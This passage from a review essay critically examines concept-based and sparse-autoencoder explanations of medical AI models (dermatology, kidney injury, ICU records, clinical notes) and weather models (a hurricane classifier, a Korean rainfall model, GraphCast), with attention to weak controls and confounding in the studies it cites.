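Letting doctors correct the concepts might work better, though Koh and colleagues had only simulated this. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology a bottleneck model that correctly diagnosed seven of the ten study images. Seven of the clinicians changed at least one concept. Their changes often made the concept values more accurate, but only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

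When clinicians left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, more often than the model was right. When they changed a concept, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing helps people calibrate their trust. A simpler explanation is that clinicians edited the concepts when they already disagreed with the diagnosis. Their accuracy was nearly the same whether they made edits (78.6%) or not (78.0%). The study also had no group that worked without AI or saw only its diagnosis, so it can't show whether the concepts helped.

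The best-designed test of this question used lay people, so it is only indirect evidence about doctors. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 705 participants to no AI, the AI's answer alone, the answer with fixed concepts, or the answer with editable concepts. Each participant classified ten items, two of which the model got wrong. When the task was to spot fraudulent emails, people who saw fixed concepts were right on 68% of the items the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer (P = 0.047). When the task was to tell two species of sparrow apart, concepts did not significantly improve accuracy on the items the model got wrong.

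About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised the editing group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, compared with 79% for the group given only the answer (P = 0.049). However, this exclusion undoes the randomisation, since people who choose to edit may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it unlikely to fully explain the result because the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

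Ud Din and colleagues found only six clinician studies that explicitly tested the safety of explanations. They conclude that concept-based and example-based methods support good judgement without making doctors complacent. This seems too generous to concept-based methods. In one of the six studies, six clinicians saw scores for named attributes and typical example images, and became more confident in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. The two clearly positive results came from designs without concepts. One showed doctors similar past cases, and the other showed evidence for and against a diagnosis.

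Heat maps have done no better. For comparison, the review cites an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps didn't reduce reliance on wrong advice even though the researchers had designed them by hand to look sensible.

An alternative is to have the doctor make a judgement without seeing the AI's answer, then combine the two. This prevents the AI's answer, with or without an explanation, from swaying the doctor. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses data from the 2024 melanoma study, among others, and reports that this method increases accuracy.

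### Evidence on patient outcomes

No prospective trial has yet shown that concept explanations improve patients' health. Ud Din and colleagues found no randomised clinical trial of explanations in medical imaging, and no study of any design that measured patient outcomes. The reader studies published since then don't measure outcomes either. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* reports that only 17 of 387 ultrasound studies evaluated their explanations rather than just displaying them.

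Four of the 51 studies in the review took place in real or nearly real clinical work. Of these, only the obstetric study used concept explanations, and its reported result is how often clinicians found them useful. In another, 45 emergency physicians received an AI's reading of chest X-rays with heat maps during routine work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

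Melanoma research has come close to testing whether explanations change doctors' treatment decisions, but has not settled the question. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared an AI with dermatologists on patients in several German centres, but did not examine explanations or the AI's effect on dermatologists' treatment decisions. In their 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues let clinicians choose between "nevus (leave in)" and "nevus (excise)", nevus being the medical term for a mole. When a clinician mistakes a melanoma for a mole, this choice determines whether a surgeon removes it, but the accuracy analysis counted both answers as the same diagnosis.

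## Kidney injury prediction from hospital records

Some medical models predict from a patient's record instead of an image. A record is a long series of blood tests, prescriptions and vital signs, each entered at its own time. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) adapted TCAV to such models. Its example is a recurrent neural network that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors detect mainly from rising blood levels of creatinine, a waste product. The network reads the record hour by hour, keeps a running memory of the patient and updates its prediction each hour.

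The usual way to explain such a model is to rank its inputs, but the rankings can be hard to use. Mincu and colleagues tried two ranking methods, and the two lists of top 15 inputs had little in common except creatinine and urea nitrogen, both kidney tests. A warming blanket came first in one list. A doctor would probably find it more useful to know whether the model responds to signs of infection.

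### Concepts that unfold over time

In a health record, a concept is often a course of events, such as a patient's kidneys working normally on Monday and deteriorating by Wednesday. No single hour of the record shows this, whereas anyone can see stripes in a single photograph. Choosing examples of a concept is also slow. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, point out that reading a patient's chart to label a condition takes much longer than labelling an image.

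Mincu and colleagues therefore wrote rules to search the records for examples, such as "normal kidney function, then an anti-inflammatory drug, then kidney injury". Patients who fit a rule may differ from other patients in many ways besides the concept. To limit these differences, the researchers matched them with control patients of similar age, sex, length of stay, time to kidney injury and in-hospital mortality.

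Each example has a time window, from t_start to t_end, in which the concept unfolds. Mincu and colleagues compared three ways of fitting a CAV to it:

- **End point:** use only the activations at t_end.
- **Whole window:** use the activations at many time steps between t_start and t_end, each as a separate example.
- **Change:** use the activations at t_end minus those at t_start.

They then computed two measures for every hour of a record. The first is the presence of the concept, which they measured by whether the activations have recently moved in the direction of the CAV, v:

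presence = (a_t − a_{t−d}) · v / ‖a_t − a_{t−d}‖

Here a_t is the activation vector at hour t, and d is a lag, such as 24 hours. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and the activations have moved by (0.3, 0.4), the score is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, the maximum. A move of (0.003, 0.004) also scores 1, because the formula divides by the size of the change. A concept that has been present at a constant level for days may not register.

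The second measure is influence, the gradient of the predicted risk multiplied by v, as in ordinary TCAV. Mincu and colleagues took the gradient of the final probability p, which flattens near 0 and 1. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a risk of 50% but about 0.01 at 99%. A concept that has already pushed the risk to 99% can therefore appear to have almost no influence. Mincu and colleagues suggest using both measures at particular moments, such as when the risk crosses the alert threshold.

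### A test with known causes

Mincu and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, because nobody knows for certain which concepts a kidney model uses. They generated 10,000 time series, each with ten features and 100 time points. Two unrelated concepts could each begin at a random moment, and each added a regular wave to its own five features. Each concept had its own label, which switched on exactly when the concept began. A recurrent network learned to predict the labels with 95.3% accuracy.

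The whole-window CAVs detected their concepts with 89–93% accuracy on held-out examples. The CAVs based on change reached only 70–76%, and some were not significant after correction for the number of tests. Presence scores were negative before a concept began and rose sharply when it did. The method identified the right concept for both labels, since only the concept that caused each label had influence scores clearly different from zero.

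This test on artificial concepts is a useful but easy check of the method. Each concept completely determined its label, so a CAV that only separated positive from negative labels would have passed. The two concepts were independent and affected different features, whereas in real patients, infection, low blood pressure and drug treatment tend to occur together, affect the same blood tests and only sometimes lead to kidney injury. The researchers also knew exactly when each artificial concept began, but in hospital records they relied on rules that may pick the wrong patients.

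The success carries over in one respect, since it shows that the calculation works on a recurrent network and can rule out an unrelated concept. It doesn't show that TCAV can distinguish a concept the model uses from another that usually accompanies it. Mincu and colleagues' program can generate harder cases, including concepts that share features, but their reported results use the simplest case. *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) recommends testing explanations on artificial data with known causes. I think the most informative test would use two correlated concepts, only one of which affects the label.

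### Four concepts in intensive care

The real test used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. It included 47,296 adults and 70,770 features, most of them missing in any given hour. The model predicted kidney injury within the next 48 hours with an AUC of 0.798. The table shows how accurately whole-window CAVs, fitted to the last 24 hours before the injury, detected each concept in the model's three layers:

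| Concept | Positive examples | Controls | Accuracy in layers 1, 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney injury | Normal kidneys, then injury | No injury | 89%, 82%, 76% |
| Anti-inflammatory drugs | Drug, then injury | Injury without the drug | 80%, 66%, 60% |
| Antibiotics | Antibiotic, then injury | Injury without an antibiotic | 61%, 65%, 63% |
| Sex | Women with injury | Men with injury | 49%, 50%, 51% |

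As a sanity check, Mincu and colleagues included kidney injury, the outcome the model predicts, as a concept. Its influence was positive at every point they examined. Because the check is circular, this result shows little more than that the calculation works.

The same concept shows why CAVs are hard to score on records. When the researchers tested the end-point CAV on all hours of other patients' records, it matched the label for only about 30% of the hours from patients who developed kidney injury. They suspected overfitting and preferred the whole-window version. But they had labelled every hour of these patients' stays as positive, including the early hours when their kidneys still worked normally, so the CAV was probably right about some of the hours counted as errors.

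Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as naproxen, can damage the kidneys. Both groups in this comparison later developed kidney injury, so the CAV should represent what is distinctive about injury after an NSAID. The rule doesn't require the drug to have caused the injury. Presence scores were slightly higher just before the injury than when patients received the drug, but control patients had similar scores near their injuries. The CAV may therefore partly represent approaching kidney injury, whatever the cause.

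The influence of NSAIDs on the prediction was small and inconsistent. Mincu and colleagues suggest that the CAV may not represent NSAIDs properly, or that the model may give them little weight. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

Antibiotics served as a stand-in for bacterial infection, and so for sepsis, a known risk factor for kidney injury. The CAV was significantly better than chance and had some influence on the predicted risk. However, several of the listed drugs, including gentamicin, vancomycin and colistin, can themselves damage the kidneys. The vector could represent infection, drug toxicity or sicker patients, and each would call for a different response from a doctor.

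In one patient, the presence score for antibiotics rose close to the time of the kidney injury rather than when treatment began. Mincu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score does more than detect a prescription. The same pattern could also occur if the vector partly represents the coming injury.

Sex was not among the model's inputs, but the model might have inferred it from other data. Mincu and colleagues checked for this because an earlier kidney model with the same design had performed worse for women. None of their concept activation vectors for sex did significantly better than chance. They caution that this doesn't prove the model doesn't use sex, because the patients may have been too varied or the time window may have been wrong.

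### Confounding and tuning

Mincu and colleagues warn that a confounder they did not match on could produce a significant CAV by itself. For instance, if doctors avoid NSAIDs in frail patients, an "NSAID" vector could partly represent good health. Matching on age and mortality would only partly remove this difference in health.

They also warn of confirmation bias, because an analyst might keep "tuning the CAV building until a concept surfaces". There are many ways to do this with records, since the analyst chooses the rule, the time window, the lag, the layer and the matching criteria, and can usually think of a medical reason for whichever combination works. Mincu and colleagues themselves tried several windows and all three kinds of CAV, though they report many of the alternatives in a supplement. Fixing these choices before computing any influence scores would reduce the risk.

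Because prescriptions are yes-or-no inputs, researchers could try a simple intervention: delete all NSAID entries from a record and see whether the predicted risk falls by more than it does after deleting an unrelated drug. The drug's effects on later blood tests would remain in the record. A fuller test needs a generator of realistic alternative records, which Mincu and colleagues consider difficult to build with so many features. They also leave open whether the explanations would help doctors choose better treatments or improve patients' outcomes.

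### Bottleneck models that build their own concepts

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Summaries of Clinical Time-series with Concept Bottleneck Models*, had the model learn its own concepts instead of writing rules. They predicted which intensive care patients would need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, using six hours of data on 28 vital signs and blood tests from 15,552 patients in MIMIC-III.

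The model computes summaries, such as average heart rate or the share of time blood pressure was below a threshold. It then combines up to 40 of them into four concepts and makes its prediction from the concepts alone. Nobody labels the concepts in advance. After training, the researchers discussed them with an intensive care specialist. In one model, all four made medical sense. For example, one combined urine output, blood pressure and urea nitrogen, which together suggest kidney function.

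Another model with about the same accuracy had two concepts similar to the first model's and two that made no obvious sense, including one that combined a measure of blood clotting with breathing rate. The data evidently support several sets of concepts about equally well, so a specialist's approval may depend on which model the researchers present.

Wu and colleagues tested the concepts in a simpler model by moving features from one concept to another. The AUC fell from 0.721 to between 0.585 and 0.635, which they interpret as evidence that the concepts are faithful. But the model gives each concept its own weight, so moving a feature changes how much it affects the predicted risk, and perhaps whether it raises or lowers it. The AUC would probably fall even if the original groups were medically meaningless.

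Lage and Doshi-Velez give users more control over what a concept means. In their system, a patient has the concept "anxiety" if the record contains at least one code from a list the user approved. An algorithm proposes codes that would improve the prediction, and the user accepts or rejects each one. A user would probably accept "generalized anxiety" and reject "other insomnia", even if including it made the concept more predictive. Anyone can read the full definition, which is impossible with a CAV. Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the system only with simulated users.

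### Concepts from clinical notes

Language models can propose concepts and also look for them in doctors' notes. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, used one to search for concepts phrased as questions, such as "Does the patient currently have diabetes?" The language model sees part of the data and suggests a replacement for one of the current concepts. The method then compares how well the old and new sets predict the rest of the data, and accepts the new concept with probability

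min(1, L_new / L_old)

where L is the likelihood of the held-out outcomes. If the new concept makes those outcomes half as likely, the method accepts it half the time. This lets the search escape from a poor set of concepts without trusting the language model's suggestions.

Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search converges on the "true" concepts as the amount of data grows. Here "true" means most predictive of the outcome, so the concepts need not be causes of it. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the language model answers each question correctly for each patient. When a hospital's data science team used the method to revise an existing model, clinicians found the result more interpretable and actionable. This is evidence that the method is useful, but not that the language model's answers are accurate.

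*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) added concepts from notes to a model that identifies acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. The concepts came from a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about discharge summaries, radiology reports and heart scans. On 50 new patients, the model recognised 95% of ARDS cases with these concepts and 57% without them.

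One added concept was whether the notes suggested that the patient had ARDS, which is the diagnosis itself. Narain and colleagues argue that concepts from notes carry less risk of leakage because doctors wrote the notes independently of the study's labels. But an expert assigned those labels by reading the same kinds of notes. The improvement may largely show that a language model can find a diagnosis that a doctor has already written down. This is useful for finding past cases, which was the study's purpose, but provides little evidence about which signs explain the diagnosis.

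The intervention test by Narain and colleagues is also flawed because it included only patients whom the models had misdiagnosed. The test replaced three concept values. In the model without notes, inserting the true values corrected 40 of 46 false alarms, and inserting the average values over all patients corrected the same number. Because there are only two possible diagnoses, any replacement that changes a wrong diagnosis corrects it. A fair test would also count how many correct diagnoses the same replacements make wrong.

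*ShifaMind* (2026) describes a bottleneck model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical text. The model makes the diagnosis from a rich representation of the evidence for each concept, while a separate part produces concept scores for people to read. Changing a score may therefore leave the diagnosis unchanged, whereas a standard bottleneck model computes its prediction from the scores.

### Sparse autoencoders on health records

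*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) examined a small model trained to predict the next event in a patient's record. The paper's SAEs had 3,072 features, 16 of them active at a time. In the first layer, almost half of the features responded to a single kind of event. In a later layer, the average feature responded to about 30 kinds. One responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which doctors combine to sedate patients on ventilators. But only 21% of features in that layer reappeared across three random seeds, so Sainsbury and colleagues treat individual features as illustrations.

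Sainsbury and colleagues also used SAE features to predict death, and their results show how easily hospital records can reveal the outcome being predicted. With data from the full hospital stay, the features reached an AUC of 0.997, but the end of a stay can include events, such as orders for comfort care, that reveal the patient is dying. With only the first 48 hours of data from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, the features reached 0.836, compared with 0.864 for simple counts of events and 0.914 for the model's original activations. The features had therefore lost information that the event counts preserved.

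Sainsbury and colleagues then tested whether the model uses particular features. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, raises a laboratory value called INR, and the model partly reproduces this effect when it generates future events. The researchers suppressed features associated with high INR and measured how much the effect changed. In most experiments they subtracted only the contribution of those features, because replacing all the activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction adds a lot of noise.

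The strongest intervention reduced the warfarin effect by 0.140, while random sets of features reduced it by 0.055 on average and by about 0.14 at most. None of the four experiments gave a result outside the range for random sets. An earlier study measured the whole warfarin effect at 0.052, so even a typical random intervention may have been enough to cancel it. The experiments do not establish that the model uses these features for the warfarin effect.

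Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, returned to the idea of a concept as a course over time. Each feature in their SAE has a small set of clinical variables and up to four time windows. The weight of a window at hour t is

g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is its centre and σ its width. With μ = 30 and σ = 4, an event at hour 30 counts fully and one at hour 38 counts about 14%. A feature can therefore represent low blood pressure together with high lactate around the thirtieth hour.

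To test faithfulness, Yeo and colleagues replaced the events their method ranked highest with other values from the same patient, and measured how much the prediction changed. Their method produced the largest change on four of five models, with an average of 0.086 on one of them, compared with 0.063 for the best alternative. On the fifth model it did much worse (0.016 against 0.071). This is good evidence that the selected events matter to the first four models, but it doesn't test whether the concepts' names are accurate.

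A language model wrote the concept names, and four clinicians rated a sample of 30, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. Without the names, explanations based on the method's concepts were no longer clearly more appealing than explanations based on single measurements. Removing the time windows had little effect on the faithfulness score, so although the windows make the concepts easier to read, they may reveal little about what the model uses.

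There is less evidence on whether these concepts work at other hospitals. Sainsbury and colleagues applied their original model, without retraining it, to records from 208 hospitals and trained a new SAE on those records. At 48 hours, the SAE features predicted death almost as well as the model's activations did (0.871 against 0.880). Because the SAE was new, this result doesn't show whether features from one hospital keep their meaning at another.

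Yeo and colleagues transferred their SAE without retraining from MIMIC-III to later patients in MIMIC-IV. Its faithfulness score fell only from 0.149 to 0.130, while that of a standard gradient method fell from 0.086 to 0.045. But both databases come from the same hospital. *Glyph* (2026) describes a system that applies fixed SAEs to several datasets and scales each feature by its average and spread at one "discovery site". This puts the numbers on a common scale, but clinicians at each hospital would still have to check that the records activating a feature fit its name.

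## A hurricane classifier and a rainfall model

Weather models should be a good place to check whether a model uses a concept, because editing a satellite image of a hurricane is much easier than inventing a realistic patient record. Researchers have tested a hurricane classifier for the concept "eye", and a rainfall model for the mechanisms that forecasters use to explain rain. The hurricane study used gradients and did not edit the eye in any image. The rainfall study altered concepts inside the model, but it shows the effect for only two forecasts and has no control.

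### The hurricane "eye"

Wendoloski, Sprague and colleagues at the Aerospace Corporation trained a network to sort tropical cyclones by strength (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Application to Tropical Cyclone CNN*, 2018). The classes were tropical depression (the weakest), tropical storm and hurricane categories 1 to 5, plus a "null" class for weather away from any storm. The network had four convolutional layers, and its input was a single infrared band, in which high, cold cloud stands out from the warmer surfaces below. It was about 90% accurate on test images.

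The roughly 14,000 images came from only 71 storms, or nearly 200 images per storm, and many were taken an hour apart and look much alike. Wendoloski and colleagues don't say whether any storm has images in both the training and test data. If some do, part of the network's accuracy may come from having trained on the same storms.

For the concept, they collected more than 50 images of eyes, fitted a CAV at the final layer and tested it on a few hundred Category 4 images from the training set. TCAV normally uses the gradient of the class score. They used the gradient of the loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the correct class, so the sensitivity becomes

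S(x) = −(gradient of the loss · v)

With the standard loss, −log p, this is positive when a step along v helps Category 4 more than it helps the rival classes.

The sensitivity was positive for 87% of the Category 4 images and 29% of the tropical depression images. Wendoloski and colleagues concluded that the eye is important for predicting Category 4 but not for predicting a depression. They called the result "obvious" and offered it as a demonstration of a method that others could apply to features they care about.

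Later work has treated the experiment more seriously, usually citing it through a conference talk by Sprague, Wendoloski and Guch (2019), *Interpretable AI for Deep Learning−Based Meteorological Applications*. For example, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, cite the talk as a case where concept analysis identified something a weather model had captured.

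The main problem is the negative examples. They came from the Amsterdam Library of Object Images, a collection of photographs of household objects. As with the melanoma vectors, the choice of negatives affects what the vector means:

| Negative examples | What could separate them from storms with an eye |
| --- | --- |
| Photographs of objects (the ones used) | Anything typical of satellite images, of storms or of strong storms, including the eye |
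| "Null" images of other weather | Anything typical of storms or of strong storms, including the eye |
| Equally strong storms with no visible eye | Mainly the eye |

A classifier could separate a hurricane from a photograph of a household object without detecting the eye at all.

The contrast between 87% and 29% is some evidence that the vector represents more than "satellite image". Both classes consist of satellite images, so that concept alone would not obviously favour Category 4 and count against depressions. The vector probably includes something associated with storm strength. This could be the eye or a dense, round core of cold cloud, which strong storms tend to have whether or not their eye is visible.

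Even this conclusion needs a comparison with random vectors, which isn't reported in the slides. In them, any score above 50% is taken as a sign that the concept matters. This rule is attributed to Kim and colleagues, but they required a significant difference from 50% over many runs. In a poster with almost the same title as the talk, Wendoloski and Guch also repeat the fit with different negative examples. They call the eye "significantly important" but give the same two percentages and no test statistic.

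A random vector could easily produce a similar contrast. Near the end of a network, the gradients for images of one class often point in similar directions, so almost any vector scores well above or well below 50%. If the two classes behaved independently, about a quarter of random vectors would score high for Category 4 and low for depressions. The share would be larger if, as seems likely, steps that favour strong storms tend to count against weak ones.

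The best control for checking whether the vector matches its name would be equally strong storms without a visible eye. Kim and colleagues had already proposed such comparisons, called relative CAVs, which use examples of related concepts as the negatives. The score should also be higher than the scores of vectors fitted to the same storm images with shuffled labels, and the test images should come from storms that were not in the network's training data.

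Researchers could test whether the network uses the eye by removing the eye from the image. In an infrared image, the eye is a warm spot in a ring of cold cloud, so replacing its temperatures with those of the surrounding cloud would remove it. If the predicted category falls by more than it does after an equally large change elsewhere in the storm, the network uses the eye.

### Where storm networks look

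Wendoloski and colleagues also made heat maps with Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by their gradients to show which parts of an image favour a class. For Hurricane Michael at Category 4, the last layer's map highlighted the dense cloud around the eye, especially to the east. In their notes, they wrote that there was perhaps too much activation in the cloud-free areas outside the storm.

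Another test gave them more reason to worry about the cloud-free areas. They took 123 images of Michael that the network had classified correctly and added small disturbances designed to cause mistakes. The network still classified one image correctly under one type of disturbance and none under another. The disturbances were most visible in the cloud-free areas. This shows that the network can change its answer while the eye is still in the image, but not that it relies on clear sky in ordinary images, because the disturbances were designed to cause as many mistakes as possible.

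Heat maps from other networks differ on whether the centre of the storm matters. In *Global versus Local* (2024), which estimates cyclone intensity, the maps were brightest near the eye in storms with high wind speeds. In *Multi-Resolution Analysis of the Convective Structure of Tropical Cyclones* (2025), a network trained on raw infrared images instead gave weight to the edges of the picture for Hurricane Eta, which was intensifying rapidly. When the researchers first broke the images down into patterns of different sizes, the network gave weight to the storm's curvature and cloud cover, and its predictions were much better. A test of whether one storm classifier relies on the eye is therefore weak evidence about other classifiers.

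A list of concepts chosen in advance can also miss what a network uses. *Improving on the explanation of patterns learned by artificial neural networks* (Radke, Baehr and Rautenhaus, 2026) instead uses a method that traces a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the patterns the network has learned. The network in the study detects tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. For the rivers, the researchers found that it responds to expected patterns, such as strong winds and elongated moisture, but also to the dry air on either side. This makes physical sense, since dry air marks where the river ends. Adding moisture to that air in the input would be a simple way to confirm that the network responds to its dryness.

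### Rain mechanisms from forecasters' reports

A hurricane's eye is visible in one image, but forecasters often explain rain by a process, such as moist air rising over mountains or two air masses meeting along a front. Kim, Choi and colleagues looked for such processes in a Korean model that forecasts rain up to six hours ahead. The model receives seven radar images covering the past hour, their average, and the location and date. It assigns each point on the map to one of eight rainfall categories, from almost none to over 30 mm per hour.

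Most of the concepts came from documents that forecasters had already written. The Korea Meteorological Administration's daily reviews of its forecasts, together with published case studies, supplied 3,147 of the 7,343 labelled samples. Confidential material from the National Institute of Meteorological Sciences supplied another 2,357. The remaining 1,839, a quarter of the total, are based on studies that used clustering algorithms to sort rainfall, although Kim, Choi and colleagues call the whole dataset human-annotated.

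Kim, Choi and colleagues kept the 63 concepts that had at least 20 samples. These include "typhoon", "isolated thunderstorm", "easterlies rainfall" and "carrot", a cloud that tapers to a point and often brings heavy rain. The quality of a label depends on who wrote the report, and they suggest having several people vote on each label in future.

Several rain systems may cross Korea at once, each with its own cause. The researchers therefore used an image-processing algorithm to separate the areas of rain, cut out the model's activations for each one and resized them to a grid of 9 by 9 cells. Only 280 of the layer's 1,024 channels were ever active, which leaves

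280 × 9 × 9 = 22,680

numbers for each rain system. The researchers fitted each concept's CAV to these numbers, with other rain as the negatives. Time needs no separate treatment, because the model has already combined an hour of radar images in each set of activations. Resizing makes a concept less dependent on where the rain falls, but it also hides the size of the system, which is one of the more obvious differences between a typhoon and a thunderstorm.

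The linear classifiers averaged 76.9% accuracy on held-out samples. This is reasonable evidence that the activations encode many of the concepts, but the figure may be too high. The researchers randomly split samples taken an hour apart, so the same typhoon could appear in both the training and the test data. They addressed this problem in the system's search for similar past cases by requiring matches to be at least a month apart. Testing the classifiers on weather from a different year would show how much this overlap matters.

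A rare concept also has very little test data. With 20 samples and a tenth of them held out, only two positive examples remain.

### Does the forecast depend on the concepts?

To measure influence, Kim, Choi and colleagues adapted TCAV to a model whose output is a map. For each rainfall category k, they added up the model's scores over the points it had assigned to that category:

Ψ_k = sum of the scores for k, over all points assigned to k

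They then computed TCAV scores as usual, with Ψ_k in place of the class score.

Ψ_k can rise without any change in the forecast. Suppose that at one point the score is 5 for "over 30 mm" and 3 for the next category down. A concept that raises the 5 to 6 counts as a positive influence, but the forecast there was already "over 30 mm" and stays the same. If a concept would spread heavy rain to new places in the forecast, Ψ_k does not include that effect, because those places are not yet in the sum.

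The concepts had the most influence on the heaviest rainfall category. Concepts usually associated with heavy rain, such as typhoons and fronts, scored high, and those that describe only movement, such as "southerlies", scored low. But "convectional" and "development" also scored low, although both matter for producing rain. Kim, Choi and colleagues suggest that the examples came from different stages of a storm, which blurred the vectors. That may well be true, but if a poor vector can produce a low score, a high score that matches expectations is weaker evidence too. They report no scores for random vectors and make only relative comparisons. They also acknowledge that the model's training favoured heavy rain, which could raise the scores of many concepts in that category.

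Their best evidence that the forecast depends on a concept is that the forecast changes when they move the activations along a CAV. In a case of easterlies rainfall from November 2020, moving them in one direction enlarged the area forecast to get more than 5 mm of rain per hour in the southern part of the system, and moving them in the other direction shrank it. In a case of scattered rain the following month, moving them along the "isolated" vector made patches of light rain grow or fade.

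So these two directions can change the forecast, an effect the hurricane study never tested for. But the experiment lacked a control that takes a step of the same length along another concept's vector. If the "typhoon" vector also increased the rain in the November case, the experiment would show only that the model has directions that increase rain. A fuller test would remove the easterlies direction from many forecasts and check whether accuracy falls more for easterlies rainfall than for other kinds.

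### What forecasters see

An interface shows forecasters a rain system, the three past systems with the most similar activations, and the five most probable concepts for each. Interviews with users determined these numbers. On average, 47% of the first three cases retrieved had the right label, compared with 19% of the first ten. That is about 1.4 correct matches among the first three cases and only 0.5 among the next seven, so showing more cases would add little.

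Each concept has a probability and an uncertainty, measured as the variance among five classifiers trained on different parts of the data. Low variance can be misleading. Melting snow reflects radar strongly and can look like heavy rain, an error known as a bright band. In one of the study's examples, the classifiers labelled bright bands as convection with nearly 100% probability and almost no variance. Kim, Choi and colleagues suggest that engineers could treat such confident answers as a warning of possible measurement errors. But real convection should also get a confident answer, so a forecaster would need some other way to tell the two apart.

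They describe the interface as ready to deploy on the weather agency's internal network. They do not report whether forecasters make better forecasts with it.

### Concepts found by clustering

The same researchers also tried to find concepts without labels, because labelling rain systems takes a lot of expert time. In *Unsupervised concept discovery for deep weather forecast models with high-resolution radar data* (2025), they grouped a model's activations with a clustering algorithm that can put one rain system in several groups. They then studied the groups and identified four familiar mechanisms: convection, fronts, air rising over mountains, and cyclones.

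They report that the method improved the silhouette coefficient by 0.54 over existing methods. For each item, this coefficient is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other items in its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. If a = 2 and b = 4, then s = 0.5. The algorithm also transforms the activations to make the groups clearer, and if this reduces a to 0.5, s rises to 0.875. The improvement therefore shows that the groups are tidy after the transformation, but the forecasting model itself works with the original activations, where they may be much less distinct.

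Forecasters at the Korean agency then judged how well examples of the same pattern belonged together. Their accuracy was 80% for examples based on human labels and 92% for examples from the clustering. There were five forecasters, according to the article's preprint, so the difference between the two figures means little. The survey is evidence that experts can recognise the groups, but it doesn't show that the forecast depends on them.

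The method also separated typhoons from polar lows, which are small, intense storms that form in cold air over the sea. Because both have a spiral shape, the researchers take the separation as a sign that the model captures the different mechanisms behind them. But polar lows form in the colder months and typhoons mostly in summer and autumn. If the model receives the date, as the one in their other study does, the season might be enough to separate them. Swapping the dates while keeping the radar images the same would test this.

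## Storm features inside the GraphCast forecasting model

Researchers have tested GraphCast, DeepMind's global forecasting model, more thoroughly than the hurricane and rainfall models. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GraphCast's activations and looked for features that track storms, rather than choosing concepts in advance. Three studies appeared between December 2025 and November 2026. The first found a cyclone feature and changed it, the second checked whether other SAEs give the same result, and the third compared changes to storm features with changes to other features.

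GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to ten days. The model was trained on ERA5, a reanalysis dataset that combines past observations with a physics-based model to estimate past weather worldwide. GraphCast represents the Earth as a mesh of 40,962 connected nodes. Each of its 16 layers updates the 512 activations at every node using information from connected nodes. Because each location has its own activations, a researcher can map where a feature is active and see whether it follows a storm.

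### A feature that follows tropical cyclones

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained SAEs on the activations after layer 8, halfway through the network. They used 40 years of weather at six-hour intervals, or about 2.4 billion sets of activations. Their main SAE has 4,096 features, 32 of them active at each node.

To look for a cyclone feature, they used maps from 2019 to 2021 on which people had marked tropical cyclones. For each feature, they fitted a classifier that predicts from that feature alone whether a node lies in a cyclone. They scored the classifiers by

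F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flagged nodes that really are in a cyclone, and recall is the share of cyclone nodes that the classifier flags. Only about one node in 10,000 is in a cyclone, so flagging every node would give an F1 of about 0.0002. The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48. The best of the 512 individual activations scored 0.01.

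So GraphCast doesn't represent cyclones in a single activation. But an SAE feature draws on all 512 activations, so the fairer comparison would be with a linear classifier fitted to all of them, which is how a concept activation vector is made. For atmospheric rivers, a single activation reached 0.30 and beat one of the SAEs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest this is because atmospheric rivers are closely tied to the amount of moisture in the air.

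None of the SAEs had a good feature for atmospheric blocking, in which a high-pressure system stays in place for days and diverts the weather around it (the best F1 was 0.1). GraphCast may not represent blocking, or the information may be spread over several features. GraphCast also receives only two states six hours apart, whereas forecasters recognise a block partly by how long it lasts.

Many features followed the time of day or the season. Two seemed to track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other variables, but say they have shown only a correlation. The seasonal cycle alone might explain the correlation, because sea ice grows and shrinks every year and GraphCast receives information about time and place. Their suggestion would be more convincing if the features also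 differed in years with unusually little ice.

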